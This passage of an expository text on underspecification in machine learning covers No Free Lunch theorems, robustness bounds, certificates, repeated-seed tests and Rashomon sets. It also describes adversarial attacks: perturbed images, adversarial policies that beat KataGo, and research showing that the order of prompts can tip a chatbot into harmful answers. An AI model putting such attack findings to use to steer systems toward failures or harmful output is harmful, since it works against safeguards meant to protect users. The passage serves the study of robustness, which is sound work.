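The theorem also covers perverse algorithms. Cross-validation tests several algorithms on data held back from training and keeps the best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares it with anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst. Across all possible correct rules, anti-cross-validation wins as often as cross-validation when wins are weighted by their size. Preferring cross-validation therefore relies on an assumption about which rules are likely, and Wolpert says nobody has ever formalised that assumption.

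Most critics attack the equal weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Rao and colleagues, who showed in 1995 that equal weights describe a completely random universe, in which the next unseen case is always fifty-fifty however many examples a learner has seen. All algorithms therefore do equally badly there. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, write that learning can succeed only if we exclude such artificial cases. Wolpert replies that he uses the equal weights as a tool for proofs and does not advocate them as a description of the world. In 1996, however, he argued that anyone who uses an algorithm has to justify the unequal weights that favour it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the burden of justification lies with whoever claims that all algorithms are equivalent, since that claim depends on the equal weights.

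They keep a weaker claim that doesn't require weighting the possible situations. For every algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. A pipeline that always returns the rule "heavy" makes no mistakes if weight is the correct criterion, but it gets all four unseen cases wrong if colour is. For a pipeline that always returns "red", these results are reversed. The data alone therefore give no reason to trust one pipeline over the other, which is again a form of rational equality.

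Nothing about reachability follows from the theorems, because they hold the algorithm fixed and average over the rules that might be correct. They don't constrain how often an algorithm returns each policy, since the equation above holds both for an algorithm that returns "heavy" on every run and for one that picks among the 16 at random.

### Inductive bias and the demand to justify it

The main reply to all these arguments is that nobody learns from data alone, because every training pipeline has an inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald develop this reply by pointing out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a class of candidate rules. The user supplies the bias by choosing the class, and we can then ask how well the algorithm does with the class it gets. The simplest such algorithm picks the rule in the class $\mathcal{F}$ that makes the fewest errors on $n$ training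 examples. Its expected error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |\mathcal{F}|}{2n}}.$$

With the robot's 256 policies and 1,000 parcels, this is about 0.05. An algorithm that picked the rule with the most errors would approach the worst rule in the class. So, relative to a given class, the sensible algorithm has a justification that the perverse one lacks.

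This guarantee doesn't help with the painted parcel. It assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and it applies only to errors on that distribution, where "heavy" and "red" both have zero error. The designers would have to choose a class that contains "heavy" but not "red". They could justify this by saying that the bins exist to keep heavy parcels off the upper shelves of a lorry, and that a parcel's colour is irrelevant to that purpose.

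A sceptic can ask how they know that. Presumably they generalised from their experience with shelves and paint, which is also a finite set of observations. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the demand for justification can continue in this way. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds such a regress less troubling than David Hume's original problem of induction, in which every inference seems to rest on one enormous assumption, that nature is uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this settles the matter, but they adopt a view that Okasha shares with Elliott Sober, that each inference needs its own assumption, which people can examine in context. After a step or two, the questions are about shelves and paint rather than machine learning, and the remaining problem is Hume's, which everyone who generalises from experience faces.

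Appealing to simplicity does not end the regress. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of its shortest description in some language. He proves that any finite set of hypotheses that fit the data can be ranked in any order of simplicity by choosing a suitable language. Giving the robot different sensors likewise reverses which of "heavy" and "reavy" is simpler. Muhlstein adds that with enough observations a learner will predict any process that a computer could generate, whatever language the learner starts with. For the robot, that process is the stream of parcels on the belt, and a learner could predict the stream perfectly without determining where a painted parcel should go.

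Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that because data underdetermine what an algorithm should infer, designers need further standards, such as simplicity, and can't cleanly separate these from social and political values. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, considers this inference too quick. Designers can choose a bias because they believe it matches the facts. For example, when Yann LeCun and colleagues built a network to read handwritten digits in 1989, they made it apply the same feature detectors across the whole image because a detector that is useful in one part is likely to be useful in others. There may be no ultimate justification for that belief, but social values couldn't provide one either, since that would require them to solve Hume's problem of induction.

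Sterkenburg nevertheless accepts part of Johnson's conclusion. LeCun's group also had to choose a loss function and a range for the network's initial weights. They used squared error because their training method needs a smooth loss, and counting mistakes doesn't give one. They made such choices partly for convenience, and the facts about digits did not require exactly these settings. Similarly, a setting chosen for convenience could make the robot favour colour, and it would then follow "red" although nobody had a reason to prefer that rule.

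### From possible rivals to trained policies

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, applies the argument of Duhem and Quine to neural networks. Some classes of network can approximate practically any function, so whatever prediction we add to the data, some setting of the weights will reproduce both. Scorzato concludes that a network's predictions depend on its architecture as well as on the data, and "in the absence of evidence to the contrary" also on the training algorithm and the initialisation.

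The premise about approximation shows only that suitable weights exist. Scorzato notes that it doesn't ensure that training finds them. His qualification about evidence is therefore best read as a caution that designers should assume the starting weights matter until they have checked, which they can do by training many times on the same data and comparing the results.

Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, agrees that networks can fit data in many ways, and argues that training usually first finds patchwork solutions, made of disconnected parts that each work locally. Once the predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to replace the patchwork with one general rule. Training does sometimes go on to find such a rule, typically when the pipeline strongly favours simpler solutions and the subject has a regularity to discover. Freeborn's example is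 modular arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. A network can first memorise the sums it has seen and later move to a method that works for all of them. While it is still memorising, it is a little like Kripke's person as the sceptic describes him, because its past answers are correct but do not come from addition. Freeborn calls his view a hypothesis, and it can only be tested by studying actual networks, because the philosophical arguments would be equally sound if training always found the general rule at once.

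### Creating the missing evidence

Astronomers once had two accounts of the planets, Ptolemy's and Copernicus's, which fitted the available observations about equally well. They couldn't rearrange the planets to decide between them, but the robot's designers can create new examples. They can paint a light parcel red and reward the robot for putting it in bin B. With the lamp off, this example leaves 8 of the 16 policies. A second light parcel painted red, with the lamp on, leaves 4. Two heavy parcels without red paint, one with the lamp off and one with it on, leave only the policy "heavy".

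Unlike astronomers, who have to discover where the sun is, the designers also decide which bin is correct. They can run the finished robot on all eight kinds of parcel, look inside its network, and retrain it with another seed or architecture if they dislike the result. Philosophers of science worry most about theories that agree on every possible observation, because no new evidence could distinguish them. Any two of the robot's policies disagree on at least one kind of parcel, so a test could distinguish them.

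This advantage shrinks as the number of situations grows. With 20 yes/no sensors instead of three, there would be 1,048,576 kinds of parcel. Scorzato notes that labelled examples can take a lot of work to collect, while a training algorithm goes through millions of new candidate models per second. With photographs, the designers may also not know which features to vary. A network can rely on a texture or a shade of background that nobody thought of as a feature, and Duhem's remark about unimagined alternatives then applies to the designers as much as to the physicist.

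## What a small change is, and what can be guaranteed under it

Whether a change counts as small depends on the measure, and a guarantee that holds under one measure may fail under another. Painting a light parcel red changes one of the robot's three sensor readings. In a photograph of the parcel, the same paint would change thousands of pixels, whereas a speck of dust on the lens would change only a few. If painted parcels arrive once a year, they hardly affect the distribution of parcels.

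### Small in probability

Suppose that two spam filters each misjudge at most 1 percent of the e-mails in the training distribution. Whenever they disagree about an e-mail, at least one of them is wrong, because each e-mail has only one right label. They can therefore disagree on at most 2 percent of the e-mails. In general, if $P$ is the training distribution and the classifiers $f$ and $g$ each have an error rate of at most $e$, then

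$$P(f \neq g) \le P(f \text{ is wrong}) + P(g \text{ is wrong}) \le 2e.$$

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a version of this for the examples in a training set. They also give a case that reaches the limit, with 100 examples, 25 of each of four kinds, and four classifiers that each get a different kind wrong. Each classifier has an error rate of 25 percent, and any two disagree on 50 examples.

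Two policies can differ a lot on the training distribution unless both are highly accurate. Marx and colleagues studied COMPAS, a data set used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. A classifier only 1 percent less accurate than the best one contradicted it on over 17 percent of the defendants. For 44 percent of the defendants, the prediction depended on which of the nearly equally accurate classifiers one chose.

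The limit of $2e$ carries over to a new distribution $Q$ if the change is small enough. Suppose that no situation becomes more than $c$ times as likely as it was in training. Then the set of situations where $f$ and $g$ disagree also becomes at most $c$ times as likely, so

$$Q(f \neq g) \le c \cdot P(f \neq g) \le 2ce.$$

With an error rate of 1 percent and $c = 2$, the two filters disagree on at most 4 percent of the new e-mails.

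No value of $c$ works for a situation that never occurred in training, since any multiple of zero is zero. Total variation distance avoids this problem. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of situations:

$$d = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The set where $f$ and $g$ disagree can gain at most $d$ in probability, so they disagree on at most $2e + d$ of the new distribution.

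For the parcel robot, the policies "heavy" and "red" both have an error rate of zero in training. If 5 percent of the parcels are now light and red, and the rest arrive in their old proportions, then $d$ is 5 percent. The two policies can therefore disagree on at most 5 percent of the parcels. They disagree on all the parcels that are light and red, so no lower limit is possible without further assumptions.

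Which limit is more useful depends on the change. The table assumes two sorting policies that each make mistakes on 1 percent of the training parcels.

| Change in the deliveries | $c$ | $d$ | Limit from $2ce$ | Limit from $2e + d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy red parcels rise from half to nine tenths | 1.8 | 40% | 3.6% | 42% |
| 5% of parcels are light and red | none | 5% | none | 7% |

All these limits apply to averages over a distribution. A limit of 4 percent allows two spam filters to disagree about every e-mail in Welsh if no more than 4 percent of the e-mails are in Welsh. The limits also don't guarantee agreement on any particular input. A single photograph has almost no probability, so two very accurate classifiers may disagree about it, or about a copy with a few pixels changed. Designers can use the limits only if they know $c$ or $d$, which they often don't before a system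 is in use.

### Small in the environment's responses

In reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, so a slight difference in how the environment responds can build up over many steps. Suppose the same policy runs in two environments with the same rewards, between 0 and $R$ at every step. Suppose also that in every state, the probabilities of the next state differ between the environments by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation.

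The value of a state is the total reward that the policy can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, the highest possible value is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, limits how far the values $V$ and $\hat V$ in the two environments can differ:

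$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\gamma \varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the limit is 9.9 out of a possible 100.

The proof looks one step ahead. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference in value for any starting state. After one step, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability has gone to different states, and the values of any two states differ by at most $R/(1-\gamma)$. Where both environments lead to the same state, the values from there on differ by at most $\Delta$. Both effects lie one step in the future, so $\gamma$ applies to each:

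$$\Delta \le \gamma\left(\frac{\varepsilon R}{1-\gamma} + \Delta\right).$$

Solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses this version to relate a policy's value in a learned simulator to its value in the real environment.

This argument overestimates the difference. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, it adds a new error of size $\varepsilon$ at every step, even for runs that have already gone separate ways. They instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. After $t$ steps, the overlap is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. When the rewards are the same and $R = 1$, this gives

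$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which is about 9.0 in the example. This limit can't be improved. Imagine a machine that earns 1 at every step in one environment, while in the other it has a chance of 0.001 per step of breaking down for good. Its value falls from 100 to about 91. For larger changes, the original lemma becomes useless. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ it allows a difference of 198, although values can't exceed 100, while the limit from Lobel and Parr is about 66.

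Engineers often train a policy in a simulator and then use it in the real world. Lobel and Parr show that a policy optimal in the simulator falls short of the best possible value in the real environment by at most twice the limit, or about 18 in the first example.

The simulation lemma limits how much a policy's total reward, or return, can change, but it doesn't limit what the policy does. It assumes that the policy is fixed, so the action in each state stays the same and only the states that the policy reaches can change. In the rare case that the policy reaches a state that never occurred in training, it may do anything, and the lemma covers this only by allowing for the worst possible reward from then on. The lemma also puts no limit on damage that the reward ignores. If the robot gets its point whether it places a parcel in the bin or throws it there, a slightly faster belt could make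 it throw more parcels without changing its return.

### Small in input distance

Suppose every training parcel weighs either 2 kg or 20 kg on the robot's scale. A policy that sends everything above 2.001 kg to bin A earns full reward, yet it treats a 2 kg parcel and a 2.002 kg parcel differently. Closeness to a training example therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that the policy will treat a new parcel the same way.

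A policy's decision on one input can guarantee the same decision on similar inputs if the policy satisfies a further condition. Suppose a robot computes a score for each parcel and uses bin A whenever the score is positive. A 20 kg parcel has a score of 5, and the score changes by at most 1 for each kilogram. Then every parcel strictly between 15 and 25 kg has a positive score and goes to bin A. This calculation requires a limit on how fast the score can change and the margin, which is how far the score is from the point where the decision changes.

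Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain the general version. A function $F$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if a change in the input never changes the output by more than $L$ times as much. Many classifiers compute one score for each class and choose the class with the highest score. If $F$ is the list of scores and we measure ordinary straight-line distance, the label can't change within a distance of

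$$r(x) = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is needed because the highest score can fall while the second-highest rises. The number $r(x)$ is called a certificate. With scores of 3.0 and 1.6, the certificate is about 0.99 if $L = 1$ and less than 0.01 if $L = 100$.

Ordinary training puts no limit on $L$ and often produces networks whose outputs change very steeply. Brau and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on one photograph, but a change of about 0.07 to the photograph reduced that margin to zero. On the same photograph, a network built to have $L = 1$ had a certificate of about 0.24. A large margin is therefore evidence of stability only if we also know how quickly it can shrink.

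An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Two groups independently described this weakness in 2013 and 2014, and later researchers found changes that people can't see in a picture or hear in a recording. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, so finding a change that works takes a search. Because such changes are rare, adversarial examples can exist next to most ordinary pictures even when a classifier's error rate is very low. Together they may have almost no probability in the training distribution, so the limits of $2e$ and $2ce$ hardly constrain them.

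One defence is to search for harmful changes during training and train the network to resist them. The search is only approximate, so an attacker with a better search may still succeed. According to Brau and colleagues, the best network of this kind on CIFAR-10 classifies 74 percent of pictures correctly under known attacks. Its developers trained it with 300 million generated pictures, and they estimate that reaching about 90 percent, where accuracy levels off, would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

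A certificate covers every change up to the stated size, including changes no attacker has tried. Engineers can get one by building the network from layers that each have $L = 1$, which keeps $L$ for the whole network at most 1. They can also classify many noisy copies of an input and take a majority vote, which gives a guarantee that holds with a chosen level of confidence. *LipNeXt* (2026) uses networks of the first kind and reports the highest certified accuracy at nearly every distance on three image datasets. The exception is a distance of 0.42 on CIFAR-10, where an older network, AOL, does better. AOL classifies 71.6 percent of the unaltered images correctly, but only 49 percent both correctly and with a guarantee up to that distance.

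Certificates are harder to obtain for language models. Their attention layers, which weigh the relevance of earlier words, are not Lipschitz, because the input determines both the weights and the values they apply to. Engineers can replace these layers with smoother ones, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the usual type of language model, with certificates as large as those of the best picture classifiers. Software errors can also invalidate a guarantee. Brau and colleagues describe a program that certified a digit classifier as stable on 98.42 percent of the test pictures, even though researchers could find adversarial examples within the certified distance.

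Certificates can reduce underspecification near the training data. If two networks both label a training picture correctly and both have a certificate of at least 0.2 there, they must agree on every picture within 0.2 of it. They may still disagree on pictures farther away. Painting a parcel red changes a photograph by much more than 0.2, so one robot could sort by weight and another by colour even if both had certificates for every training picture. A certificate also shows only that a label is stable, so a robot that puts a painted parcel in the wrong bin may have as large a certificate for that picture as a robot that puts it in the right one.

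### Attacks on Go programs and flaws that models share

An opponent can lead a policy into unusual situations without changing the rules of the environment. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The attackers won more than 97 percent of their games against it. They did not play Go well by normal standards, but they steered the game into positions where KataGo made serious blunders. Human experts could learn to do the same without a computer.

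None of the limits above rules this out. KataGo's opponent is part of its environment, and a new opponent can change the probability of the next position by far more than 0.001 at every move. The attackers also chose their moves to reach KataGo's weak positions, so it doesn't help that such positions are rare in ordinary games.

KataGo's developers responded by adding the missing evidence to its training. From December 2022, they started a small share of the program's practice games from positions based on the attack, at first 0.08 percent and later a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that newly trained attackers still beat the improved versions. One of them won 91 percent of its games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, using a different kind of trick that led KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones. This trick worked less well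 when KataGo searched more positions before each move.

The 2022 attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that it had never been trained against. When separately trained systems have the same weakness, underspecification may not be the reason. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that ordinary photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that help image classifiers predict the label. Networks learn to use these patterns because doing so reduces errors, and an attacker who alters the patterns can fool many networks at once.

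If this explanation is correct, a network that ignored the patterns would make more mistakes on the training distribution, so the specification would favour the network with the weakness rather than leave the choice open. For example, suppose the robot's scale reads one heavy parcel in fifty as light, while its colour sensor never fails. The policy "red" still earns full reward in training, but a policy that relies on the scale loses a point with each misread parcel. Training then favours "red" whatever the random seed, because the reward doesn't match the designers' goal of sorting by weight.

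Go programs may instead share their weakness because their similar architectures and training methods lead to similar policies. In that case, the specification allows a better policy, but the training pipelines don't produce it. A program without the weakness would presumably win at least as many practice games, so the reward doesn't favour the weakness. An attack that works against several programs doesn't show which explanation is right, though repeated training runs can at least show whether a flaw varies from run to run.

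### Small in wording

The number of edits is a poor measure of how much a request's meaning has changed. Adding "not" changes one word and can reverse the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may replace every word. Brau and colleagues describe certificates for text classifiers that guarantee the same label for any text within a certain number of edits of the original. Such a guarantee would cover the text with "not" added, even though its label perhaps ought to change, and might not cover the paraphrase, whose label ought to stay the same.

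Researchers therefore usually test language models on different wordings and compare the results. In *AlienBench* (2026), models invent a creature from another planet and receive a score for its novelty. Mistral Large 4, the most sensitive model in the comparison, averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five alternatives. The alternatives were not all exact paraphrases, and the one with the highest score also asked how the creature lives. The prompt that began "Envision a creature found on an alien world" made almost no difference.

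Another experiment found that rewording prompts had no statistically reliable effect on the average choices of any of the four models tested. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) uses prompts such as one in which rain starts to fall on an unframed watercolour and on a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat, and measures how often models put the dog first. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 of these prompts, and other models judged the new versions and removed unsuitable ones, leaving 262 for the test. A model could still change its answer to many individual prompts if the changes in one direction cancelled those in the other.

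Averages can also hide the worst cases. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark by Cao and colleagues, who gave models several equivalent versions of each request. Even strong models did substantially worse on the least favourable wording, and it was often hard to predict which wording that would be. A model that handles a typical paraphrase well may still fail on one that somebody has searched for, much as an image model that tolerates random noise may still fail on adversarial examples.

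The wording of the answers can also affect which one counts as the model's choice. Many multiple-choice tests count the answer whose text the model assigns the highest probability, so a correct answer in an unusual phrasing can lose to a wrong one in a familiar phrasing. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) instead gives each answer the score of its most probable paraphrase. On four models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, this typically brought results on the English and Spanish versions of the same tests closer together, so the original difference partly reflected phrasing.

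It is hard to tell which feature of a prompt causes a difference. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures how well language models agree when they grade other models' answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a set of prompts written to vary how strictly they demanded an output format, agreement rose by only 0.005 for each step on a four-level scale of strictness. In an earlier set, it had risen by 0.076 per step, apparently because the stricter prompts also differed from the others in other ways.

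Adding examples to a prompt can have a larger effect than rewording it. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly* describes an experiment in which models had to write at a requested level of formality. When the prompt included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach every level within five rounds of feedback, but SmolLM3-3B could not. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to the most capable models.

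### The order of questions

In October 2026 the journal *Patterns* published a study by two physicists, Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, on how earlier parts of a conversation affect later answers. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reports their claim that the order of a user's prompts can push a chatbot from helpful answers to harmful ones. In one experiment they asked GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, about vaccines, hurting other people and self-harm. UA.News' *Physicists propose formula to detect undesirable AI responses* reports that the answers that followed were acceptable when "Are vaccines harmful?" came first and worrying when it came last.

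The preprint *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) explains the mechanism with a simplified model that represents the prompt, the acceptable answers and the undesirable answers as vectors $A$, $B$ and $D$. At each step, the model computes a weighted average of everything in the conversation so far and continues with the kind of answer whose vector has the larger dot product with this average. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it is larger when the vectors are long and point in similar directions.

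The preprint illustrates this with $A = (0.4, -0.3)$, $B = (0.8, 0)$ and $D = (0.9, 0.5)$. The prompt favours an acceptable answer, because $A \cdot B = 0.32$ and $A \cdot D = 0.21$. But acceptable answers themselves favour an undesirable one, because $B \cdot B = 0.64$ and $B \cdot D = 0.72$. As acceptable answers accumulate, they count for more in the average, until the undesirable answer wins. For a single prompt, the predicted number of acceptable tokens before this happens is

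$$n^* = \frac{(A \cdot B - A \cdot D)\, e^{A \cdot B / T}}{(B \cdot D - B \cdot B)\, e^{B \cdot B / T}},$$

rounded up, where $T$ is a constant that depends on the model's architecture. If the result is negative because the prompt already favours the undesirable answer, the prediction is an immediate switch. Each earlier question or answer adds a term to the numerator and can bring the switch forward or delay it. The same question can therefore get a different answer depending on whether it comes first or last.

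Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters. It correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 16 of 18 cases, or 15 of 16 when two cases that were too close to call are left out. Always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13 of the 18, so the test shows only a modest advantage. The formula has trouble with negation, because the vector for "The Earth is not flat" resembles that for "flat" even though the sentence is an acceptable answer.

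Press accounts of the published version give slightly different figures. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports that the formula predicted 19 of 21 cases correctly across seven models, while Homeland Security Newswire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* gives 18 of 19. The researchers could not test the formula on ChatGPT or Claude because outsiders cannot access those models' internal vectors.

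UA.News reports that Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, who was not involved in the study, advises caution. He objects that the formula reduces a complex system to one small component and leaves out safety training, and that the tests used older models rather than current assistants. Johnson replied that the tested models work on the same mechanical principles as advanced ones and that some had billions of parameters. Even if the principles are the same, safety training can change the vectors. According to the preprint, it could move $B$ and $D$ far enough apart to prevent the switch for particular topics, but nobody outside the companies can check how often it does so in their models.

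GPT-2's behaviour is also weak evidence about underspecification. Its training rewarded it for predicting text from the web, not for giving safe advice, so a harmful answer doesn't necessarily conflict with its specification. Later answers should often depend on what came before. All of these answers, like the 80 replies about Feynman, came from one trained model, so they don't show whether the training data determine how question order affects the answers.

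## Repeated training on the same data

One trained model isn't enough to tell whether the training data and reward determined its behaviour, so researchers run the same training pipeline several times, changing only the random seed, and compare the resulting models. If two models do equally well on held-out data but respond differently to a new input, the data and reward didn't determine how to respond to it, because both models were trained with the same ones.

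### The repeated-seed test

Suppose the parcel robot's designers train ten robots, each with a different seed, and all ten sort every held-out parcel correctly. The designers then put a light parcel painted red on each robot's belt. Six robots send it to bin B and four send it to bin A. We already knew from counting policies that the specification doesn't determine which bin this parcel goes in. The test also shows that training can produce at least two of the 16 policies, which we couldn't learn from counting alone.

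If all ten robots use bin A, the result is harder to interpret. The specification may favour the mistake, as it would if the scale misread some training parcels and the colour sensor never failed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020), which introduced the test in its current form, calls this a structural failure. One of its examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink reflects the doctors' judgement, so a classifier that ignored it would make more mistakes on the training distribution, and we should expect every well-trained run to use it.

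The ten robots may also agree because the pipeline's inductive bias leads to "red" every time, even though "heavy" would score just as well. The test can't distinguish this from a structural failure, so only disagreement between runs gives a clear answer. Ten runs may be too few. If one seed in five led to "heavy", the chance that none of the ten robots learned it would be $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percent.

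The comparison is fair only if the runs score equally well on held-out data. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight language models, trained with the same recipe and different seeds, that did not meet this condition. Five had a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three had 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5 (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). Comparing a good run with one of these three would show that training sometimes fails, but not whether several policies fit the data equally well.

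After this check, the experimenters give the models a stress test, which measures behaviour that ordinary held-out tests don't. D'Amour and colleagues then ask whether the runs differ more on the stress test than on the held-out data, and whether the held-out score predicts the stress-test score. If the held-out score is predictive, the runs were probably not equally good to begin with. The experimenters also need to rule out chance, since two equally good classifiers can easily differ by a couple of points on a 300-picture test.

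In one of the paper's experiments, ten classifiers of skin conditions differed only in the random starting weights of their last training stage. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than it did overall. Small groups would produce some of this variation by chance, so the researchers estimated how much by shuffling the skin types among the test pictures. Chance could easily explain the variation for one skin type with 437 pictures, but for another with 798 pictures, only about 3 percent of the shuffles produced variation as large as that observed. The researchers call these results exploratory, which seems right because they looked at several skin types.

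### An epidemic with two forecasts

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard model of an epidemic. Let $s$ be the share of the population that can still catch the disease and $i$ the share that is infected. Infected people pass the disease on at a rate $\beta$ and recover at a rate $\gamma$:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta s i, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \beta s i - \gamma i.$$

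At the start, almost everybody can catch the disease, so $s$ is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta - \gamma$. We can estimate this difference from early case numbers, but not the two rates separately.

For example, a disease with $\beta = 0.5$ per day and $\gamma = 0.25$ per day keeps people infectious for four days on average, while one with $\beta = 0.35$ and $\gamma = 0.10$ keeps them infectious for ten. Infections grow at a rate of 0.25 per day in both cases. If ten people in a city of a million are infected on day 0, the model predicts about 1,480 infected people on day 20 for either disease.

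Infections stop rising when $\beta s = \gamma$, because each infected person then infects one other person on average before recovering. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating from $s = 1$ gives $i = 1 - s + (\gamma/\beta)\ln s$, so the share infected at the peak is

$$i_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\left(1 + \ln\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right).$$

At the peak, about 15 percent of the city (roughly 153,000 people) would be infected with the first disease, or about 36 percent (roughly 356,000 people) with the second. A forecaster with only the early case numbers couldn't tell which to prepare for.

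When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early case numbers with a standard optimiser, the forecast depended on their starting guess for how long people stay infectious. Like the random seed in a neural network, the guess does not affect how well the model fits the early data, but it does affect which of the well-fitting forecasts comes out. Epidemiologists narrow down the forecasts by adding other evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus, much as a painted parcel with the right label narrows down the policies the robot could learn.

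The paper also analyses a simplified neural network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. Two very large networks of this kind with different random weights have practically the same error on the training distribution. But for either network, an attacker can find a small shift that, when added to every input, roughly triples its error in the paper's example and hardly affects the other network. The attack on Go programs described earlier worked on several separately trained systems, but this weakness depends on the random weights. The specification therefore does not determine how the simplified network responds to a small change.

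### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote about equally good models in 2001, well before the current work on random seeds. He called their existence the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same death. An analyst who wants to predict something from five of 30 available variables can choose the five in 142,506 ways. Breiman pointed out that many of the resulting equations usually fit almost as well as the best one but suggest different explanations.

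The Rashomon set contains all models in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose error $R$ is within a margin $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible error:

$$\{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R(g) + \epsilon \,\}.$$

For the parcel robot, this set contains the 16 policies that earn full reward when the margin is zero. If the four training situations are equally common, getting one of them wrong reduces the reward by a quarter. A margin of 25 percent therefore adds the 4 × 16 = 64 policies that make exactly one such mistake, for a total of 80.

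Predictive multiplicity means that models in the Rashomon set give conflicting predictions for the same input. For example, Marx and colleagues' COMPAS classifiers were almost equally accurate but contradicted each other about many defendants. A large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee multiplicity, because models with different weights can make the same predictions. Swapping two units in a neural network along with all their connections, for instance, changes the weights but not the predictions.

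Researchers can sometimes explore the Rashomon set without repeated training runs. D'Amour and colleagues did so with models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from their genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so which one a model uses from each group hardly affects its accuracy. They built 1,000 models that used different variants from these groups. All performed about equally well on British people, who made up most of the training data, but their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds. A model's rank in the British group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other group (0.135).

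Repeated training usually finds only a handful of models from the part of the Rashomon set that the pipeline can reach, so D'Amour and colleagues treat the test as conservative. Disagreement between runs shows that training does not determine the behaviour, but agreement does not show that it does, because the runs may have missed other good models that behave differently.

### Distorted photographs

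In the paper's experiment with photographs, the researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet data set 50 times, each with a different random seed. They also took one copy of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on 300 million other pictures, and ran the final training on ImageNet 30 times, varying only that stage. The stress tests used ImageNet test pictures at the strongest level of distortion and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

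The table shows the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

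The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A run's accuracy on ordinary pictures didn't reliably predict its accuracy on distorted ones, so the designers could not have used a held-out test on ordinary pictures to find the best run for pixelated ones.

However, most of the damage was common to all the runs. Pixelation reduced the average accuracy of ResNet-50 by 56 points, whereas a typical run was only about 2 points above or below that average, and no seed came close to avoiding the drop. The seed therefore explains why some runs did somewhat better, but the large drop must come from something the runs share, such as the architecture or the lack of pixelated pictures in the training data.

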